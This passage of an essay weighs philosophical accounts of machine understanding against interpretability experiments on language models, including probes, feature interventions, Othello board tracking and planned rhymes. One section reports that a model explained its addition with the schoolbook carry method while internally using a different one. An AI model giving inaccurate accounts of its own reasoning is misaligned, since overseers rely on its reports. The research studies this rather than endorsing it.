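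This is a clear criterion for generalisation, and unlike a Turing test, it depends on how a system produces its answers. But it is a very weak requirement for knowledge. A program that repeats whatever is typed has a short, fixed description and an unlimited number of independent outputs, so by this criterion it knows the domain of repeating things. Choi can accept this because copying is a real, if trivial, ability. Choi leaves aside consciousness and a full account of understanding.

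Choi goes further in claiming to refute Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, at least in domains where we can specify which answers are correct. On this view, meaning in such a domain is just an arrangement of functions that produces correct outputs. But whether an output is correct depends on what the symbols mean. Take a circuit that adds two three-digit binary numbers and drops any fourth digit from the result. If a high voltage means 1, the circuit might receive 010 and 011 (2 and 3) and produce 101 (5). If a high voltage means 0, the same inputs are 101 and 100 (5 and 4), and the output is 010 (2). On this second reading, the circuit always adds the two numbers plus one. Here 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, or 1010 in binary, which becomes 010 when the fourth digit is dropped. So the circuit adds perfectly on the first reading and gets every sum wrong on the second. Its rules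 are equally general on both, so we can't use them to decide which reading is right.

### Meaning as a place in a network

A larger network of symbols might leave less room for such rereadings. According to conceptual role semantics, an expression means what it does because of how a thinker uses it in perceiving, reasoning and deciding. The clearest example is "and". Someone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers each of these from the longer sentence, knows more or less everything about what the word means. The role of "hamburger" is much more complicated. It includes the inference from "she ate a hamburger" to "she ate something", the expectation that a hamburger will be hot, and perhaps a decision to order one.

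The word "hamburger" has no such role in Block's table, because the table never infers one sentence from another. It has a small role in Schank's restaurant program, which can infer from a story that a customer ate. The theory therefore explains why the table understands nothing better than a behavioural criterion does. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if every connection in the network contributes to meaning, then a cook and a vegetarian can't mean the same thing by "hamburger", because they draw different conclusions about it. This is a serious problem for a theory of what words mean, but it matters less for a theory of understanding, because understanding comes in degrees. We can say that the cook and the vegetarian are talking about the same food and that the cook understands it better.

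William Rapaport's syntactic semantics goes further than most versions of the theory. Semantics is usually understood as a relation between symbols and things outside the system, but Rapaport points out that a thinker has access to those things only through its own internal representations of them. Once the system represents both the word and the thing, the relation between them holds among symbols inside the system, and Rapaport calls any relation among symbols syntactic.

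Rapaport's best example is Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller could already make the finger movements, much as the man in the Chinese room handles squiggles, but now she realised that they named the water flowing over her hand. On his account, she linked her internal representations of the word and the water. Rapaport and Karen Ehrlich also worked on a program to learn words from context. From a few passages of Malory's stories about King Arthur, together with background knowledge, it inferred that a "brachet" is a kind of hunting dog.

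Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt defended machine understanding in "A Chinese Room that Understands" (2002). They accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program which passes the Turing test must understand, but thought he had not refuted the claim that some programs do. In their view, to understand a word is to have its intension, roughly a test for picking out the things it applies to. They described existing programs that had learned such tests by associating words with things detected through sensory input. They also argued that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can inspect the machine's program and see which tests it uses.

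### What the network leaves open

Relations among symbols can't determine what the symbols refer to. Suppose a system stores three sentences, "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cal" and "Ann is taller than Cal". On the obvious reading, all three are true. Now let "Ann" refer to Bea and "Bea" to Ann. The sentences all stay true if "is taller than" now stands for a relation that holds only between Bea and Ann, between Ann and Cal, and between Bea and Cal. The system would make the same inferences as before. Hilary Putnam showed that this works for a network of any size, as long as we swap the objects and adjust every relation to match.

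The philosopher David Lewis replied that the new relation is highly unnatural, and that words refer to natural properties and relations when they can. This excludes the unnatural readings, but it appeals to facts about the world, not to relations among symbols. It also doesn't help when the alternatives are equally natural. In another of Putnam's examples, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and her counterpart there could have made all the same inferences with the word "water", but each would have been talking about the liquid on her own planet.

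Rapaport might answer that understanding concerns how things are from the thinker's point of view, and that Keller needed only her own representations. But Keller's breakthrough depended on water running over her hand, and a theory that mentions only the link between two representations doesn't explain what makes the second one about water. Simon and Eisenstadt avoid this difficulty because their tests respond to actual things. Their account therefore relies on causal relations to the world as well as internal organisation, so it has to explain why a test that responds to both dogs and wolves is a test for dogs.

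Block himself favoured a two-factor account, in which a state's meaning consists of its internal role and its relation to the world. This seems the best way to use conceptual roles in a criterion of understanding. A state would be about hamburgers because of its causes or history, and its role would determine how well the system understands them. Neither factor is enough alone, since a single neuron may represent an edge without understanding anything, and a rich network of symbols may not be about anything in particular.

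### Five systems from outside and inside

The thermostat uses its state only to turn the heat on and off. It cannot infer anything from that state that would serve another purpose, so by the two-factor account it understands nothing about temperature, even if its state is about warmth.

A dog would lose the imitation game, which illustrates why passing can't be necessary for understanding. The intentional stance nevertheless predicts its behaviour very well. If we know that the dog wants its dinner and has heard a tin opening, we can predict that it will come to the kitchen by whichever door is open. The state that brings it there also helps it find the bowl and ignore a ball. It therefore has some understanding of its dinner, though it wouldn't understand a sentence about dinner.

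Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If they are that good on every topic, the rulebook can't be a lookup table, and the symbol for hamburgers must have a rich role in the whole system. The symbol has no such role for the man who follows the rules, who couldn't use it to order a hamburger. The system comes much closer to understanding than he does, and closer than Schank's program did. It still lacks the other factor, because the connection between its symbols and hamburgers comes from the people who wrote the rules.

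A robot would meet the two-factor account to some degree if it learned to recognise cups through its camera and could use the same internal state to fetch a cup, answer a question about cups and infer that a dropped one may break. A robot that had only a stored response to each image would not, although the two might behave alike for a short time.

The language model passes the Turing test and is too small to store a table of replies to every possible conversation, so it must use general methods, but its conversation doesn't reveal which. It might answer a question about a restaurant by keeping track of who ordered what, by relying on patterns in how people write about restaurants, or by a mixture of the two that varies with the question. Turing knew how hard it can be to work out a machine's method from its replies. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered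 any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a new number.

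## What experiments on language models can show

Turing defied anyone to work out his Manchester program from its answers, but reading the program would have revealed its method at once. A language model is harder to explain, even though researchers can inspect every number in it and repeat any calculation exactly. Training produced its methods and nobody wrote them down, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

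### From a text to its next word

Suppose a model receives the text "Fish swam near the muddy bank". The model replaces each token with a vector, and the vector for "bank" is at first the same as it would be in a sentence about money. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. At "bank", it may give the most weight to "fish" and "muddy" and add information from them to the vector. The second part works on one position at a time and can add facts the model learned in training. For example, if a vector represents the Golden Gate Bridge, this part can add that the bridge is in San Francisco.

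After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The weights, which are the numbers that control what each layer does, start out random. During training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The penalty is −ln p, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.30, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. An automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later training on instructions and human rankings changes the same weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that this training doesn't just put a removable filter on top of them. The weights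 then stay fixed while people use the model.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training goal tells us little about how a model achieves it. On their view, a model could contain more than statistics about which words follow which, even though the penalty depends only on the next token. Similarly, a student whose teacher marks only the final answers might memorise them or might learn the subject.

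### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program that tries to read a particular fact from a model's vectors. To test whether a model registers that a text is about money, researchers collect vectors from texts that are about money and texts that aren't. They then look for a list of numbers **w** and a number b such that, for a vector **x**,

**w** · **x** + b

is positive for texts about money and negative for the others. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If **w** = (2, −1) and b = −1, the vector (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe classifies the text as being about money. The vector (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the probe classifies that text as being about something else. The researchers then try the probe on new texts.

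If the probe succeeds, the vectors carry the information, but the model may not use it, just as a tree doesn't use the information in its rings. A complicated probe may also compute much of the answer itself. A program can reconstruct a chess position from a list of moves, but we wouldn't say the list contains a picture of the board.

In an intervention, researchers change part of a vector and see what happens to the output. Suppose they replace the part that seems to represent money with one that seems to represent rivers, and the model starts writing about fishing. This is better evidence that the model uses the state, because changing a by-product would not have changed the output. But the researchers need to predict a *specific* change, since any large enough disturbance will affect what a model writes.

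Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 intervention on the model Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's vectors from a few directions, or "features", out of a very large set. They could then look at what activated a feature, instead of choosing a fact in advance and using a probe to look for it. One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and weakly or not at all to similar bridges. When the researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

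One internal state therefore responded to many descriptions of the same thing and affected what the model wrote, which is part of what conceptual role semantics requires. But such an extreme intervention reveals little about what the feature normally does, and it doesn't explain what makes the feature *about* a bridge.

### A board the model never saw

In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour, so a disc's colour can change after it is placed. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even after an opening that they had left out of its training, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

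Li and colleagues then tried to read the position of the discs from the model's vectors. Simple probes like the one above did badly, but more complicated ones were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares. To check that the probes weren't computing the position themselves, the researchers changed the colour of a disc in the model's internal record. The model then produced moves that were legal only in the altered position. Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal representations of the board in larger and more recent models.

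Later work also complicated the result. Nanda and colleagues found that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found many narrow rules inside the model, including one that updates certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbouring squares occupied. The model may therefore track the game with many special-case rules rather than a general procedure for turning discs over. Such rules can still keep an accurate record, but they are less likely to work in unfamiliar positions. The board is also far simpler than most of what people write about, since it has only 64 squares, each in one of three states.

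The Othello experiments are good evidence that a model trained to predict tokens can do more than match surface patterns, but they don't establish that its states are about a board. One version of the model was trained on random computer-generated games, which involved no discs or players. A game played with lamps that switch one another on and off could have produced the same lists of moves. The interventions identify the structure that the model tracks, but as with the electronic gate, we need other facts to determine what that structure represents.

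### Hidden steps and planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model using 30 million features, and used it to form hypotheses about which features affected which others. They then tested these hypotheses by intervening in the original model.

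In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It correctly answered "Austin", but it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an inference and a shortcut at the same time.

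The researchers also looked at how the model writes rhymes. Given a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the line, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

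This is evidence that a language model can have internal plans as well as plans in the text it writes. The planned word is in place before the model writes the line and guides its choice of other words, which is part of what Bratman expects of an intention. But the plan is very short, and having such a state doesn't settle whether the model *means* to rhyme. The result also has no bearing on Searle's gap. Given the same text, the weights fix the model's internal states, so the planned word has sufficient causes.

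Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined, but couldn't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method had missed one.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested newer Anthropic models more systematically. For each word, they looked for a direction in a model's activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say the word immediately or later. When a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they found the direction for "spider" in its intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced that direction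 with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "ant" had worked only because it already contained a little of the answer "6". Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the models worked out the animal before the number of legs.

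Another experiment tested whether a model could use the same state for several purposes. If a model uses one representation of France to answer questions about its capital, language and continent, replacing it with China should change all three answers. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps (40 per cent) produced the answer that fitted the replacement. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53 per cent). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

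These results support the claim that models have states with a rich conceptual role. The many failed swaps are harder to interpret. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may have missed the relevant state, or the models may have answered some questions in a different way.

### What a model can report

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

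The model had learned to describe addition as people do, and had separately learned its own way of adding. Its explanation misdescribes its method, but it may still have some grasp of addition. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model could use the same piece of arithmetic in different settings.

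The false explanation weakens Turing's proposal to detect rote learning with an oral examination. If a model can explain a method well without having used it, the explanation is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. The explanation is still evidence that the model has learned to explain addition, which a student also has to learn.

Some of a model's reports about itself do depend on its internal states. *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (Kim, 2026) describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as ships, to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, the most capable model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, significantly more often than when Lindsey added a random vector of similar size. But Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models in 2025 and found no sign that a model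 knew more about its own linguistic probabilities than a similar model could predict. Kim notes that these models were less capable than the ones that did best in Lindsey's experiments, and that the two studies measured different things.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even reliable self-reports would show only a causal connection. On this view, making a real claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and bearing the consequences if it fails. No experiment on a model alone could show that it does this, and Fenoglio intends that result. But a dog doesn't take on such commitments either, and we don't conclude that it has no beliefs. The requirement seems better suited to making assertions than to having thoughts.

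Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use information without being able to report it. They gave a model Spanish passages and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The result was similar across eight passages.

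Neuroscientists similarly distinguish information that a person can report and reason with from processing that goes unnoticed. According to global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the new findings with the human workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and describe "several points of close similarity". Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge differences. In the brain, activity circulates between regions, while a model computes each token in a single pass through its layers.

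These experiments are relevant to consciousness only in the first of Block's two senses, availability for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. If Searle and Horgan are right that original intentionality depends on experience, the experiments can't establish that a model has original intentionality.

### Finding a rule and predicting an orbit

Some experiments test whether a model has learned the principle behind its correct answers. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is another study by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a tiny model to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113 as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. At first the model memorised the sums in its training set and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

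Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The model had learned to treat numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock face, 9 hours is a turn of 270° and 5 hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The model adds angles using the standard formulas

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

and combines the results from circles turning at five different speeds to single out the right answer. By disabling the parts that carried out this method, and then disabling everything else, the researchers could follow how the general method gradually took over from the memorised sums.

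The model had replaced a table with a method, a difference that Choi's measure of intelligence density is meant to capture. Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding", because one rule connects all the sums. However, the model was very small, and it learned the rule only when training also penalised large weights. The method also does not determine whether its numbers stand for hours, days or nothing.

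Other models predict well without finding the principle. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets. Kepler had described these paths, and Newton later explained them by a force between each planet and the sun,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The model predicted the paths very accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it on a small amount of data from a new task and looked at how it extrapolated. Its predictions of the forces did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that fitted them best made no physical sense.

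*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain this failure. It notes that the failure occurs even when a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trains on 20 billion tokens.

Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that a system has grasped the principle behind what it predicts. But a system can understand something without grasping that principle. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before Newton, and they were certainly thinking about the moon. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a language model has learned about gravity, because it can learn from physics textbooks as well as from lists of positions.

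### Consistent answers and misapplied concepts

Methods like these explain only some of what a model does, so we often have to judge its understanding by its answers alone. One correct answer may come from luck or memorization, so it matters whether the model still answers correctly when we repeat or reword the question.

Suppose a model gets 97 per cent of a set of easy questions right on a single try, but only 86 per cent right on all five tries. Occasional random slips could produce this drop. If the model has a 97 per cent chance of getting a question right on each try, independently of the other tries, it will get it right five times in a row about 86 per cent of the time, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

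The lower score therefore wouldn't mean that the model failed to understand 14 per cent of the questions. Errors that reliably followed particular wordings would be more worrying, because they would suggest that the model was responding to the wording rather than the meaning of the question.

A 2025 study of "Potemkin understanding" found that models could define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a failure that random slips explain less well. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme but can't supply a rhyming word seems not to have connected the explanation with the practice. Such a failure counts against the concept having a rich conceptual role in the model, even if the model's definition is perfect. It doesn't show that the model understands nothing else, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

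People who can define a concept can usually use it, and people who can solve the hard problems in a subject can normally solve the easy ones. Our tests rely on these connections, which may not hold in language models. A correct definition may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, and a silly mistake may be weaker evidence of ignorance.

### Understanding in several parts

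Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer instead of whether language models understand. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. Understanding the state of the world means connecting facts and tracking changes, as the Othello model does with its board. Principled understanding means finding the rule behind many facts.

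In their view, a model is a "motley mix" of these abilities and much cruder ones. When Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for a few inputs, it became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Different mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found parts of models that correctly handle the logical form of an argument but are overridden by other parts that respond to whether its premises are plausible. A model may then reject a valid argument because a premise is absurd. People are prone to the same error, though Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing and overriding our shortcuts.

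This approach can explain why a model understands one question and only appears to understand the next, but it works less well as a complete criterion for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding consists in grasping connections, and a connection between two internal states is a connection between Texas and Austin only if the states are about those places. To explain what makes the states about those places, they rely partly on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of training.

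Kim divides understanding differently, into a structural part S, a self-modelling part M and a phenomenal part P:

U = (S, M, P)

S is how well a system's internal states reflect the relations between things in the world, M is how far its reports about itself depend on its states, and P is whether it has experiences. Kim thinks that current models have substantial S and a little M, and leaves P open. The Chinese room has almost no S or M but a lot of P, because there is a conscious man inside it. Kim concludes that the room shows only that consciousness isn't enough for understanding.

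According to Kim, the Chinese room is persuasive because we imagine a man looking up unconnected symbols in a fixed book that somebody else wrote. Language models are different, because they learn their own rules and their vectors stand in complex relations to one another. Models trained on images also arrange concepts somewhat as models trained on text do. A 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues found that much of the overall resemblance disappears after correcting for model size, but concepts close together in one model still tend to be close together in another. Kim infers that the structure of the world shapes both kinds of model. That is plausible, but some of the shared structure may come from people's choices about what to photograph and write about.

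Kim's description of the room combines two candidates for understanding, the man and the whole system. The man has the experiences, but S is low because of what the rule book contains. The man alone knows a great deal about the world, though not through Chinese. We can't assume that the system has the man's experiences, and S may not be low for the system, since Searle says its answers are as good as a native speaker's. As Choi argued, a finite rule book that can produce such answers must contain general methods. It could even contain the weights of a language model, which stay fixed while people use the model.

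Kim is right that the picture of a dusty rule book makes Searle's argument feel stronger than it is, and says that this doesn't refute Searle's conclusion. The three-part account is most useful for keeping questions separate. For example, an experiment in which a model names an injected concept raises our estimate of M but doesn't change our estimate of P. But the account doesn't specify how much of each part a system needs in order to understand, or whether it could understand without any P.

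### How Searle might reply

The following reply is reconstructed from Searle's published arguments, not from anything he wrote about these experiments. He would probably imagine the man in the Chinese room computing a language model's output by hand from its weights, given enough time. When Lindsey and colleagues swap the model's representation of Texas for that of California, the man would replace some numbers with others and eventually produce the symbols for "Sacramento", without knowing that the question was about a city. He would be equally ignorant of this whether a programmer or a training procedure had produced the numbers.

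Searle would add that the researchers supply the label "Texas", while the machine contains only numbers, or strictly only voltages, that affect one another. In his view, if a model reports an injected thought, one meaningless state has merely caused another. Even a perfect copy of the brain's pattern of activity would, he thinks, lack understanding unless it also had the brain's causal powers.

The man's ignorance in Searle's Chinese room is still evidence only about the man. Searle would be right that the researchers chose the label, but they didn't invent the pattern it describes. If they had called the internal state "number 17", swapping it would still have changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment shows what the state does inside the model, but whether the state is about Texas, and not something else with the same role, depends on its causes or history.

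A similar experiment on a person would have the same limits. Suppose neuroscientists found the brain activity involved in someone's thought of Texas, replaced it with the activity for California, and heard her say "Sacramento". They would have learned how she gets from a city to a state capital, but not what makes her thought a thought about Texas, whether she is conscious, or whether her decision to answer had sufficient causes. We already assume that she is conscious and that her thoughts are about things, but both are in dispute for the model.
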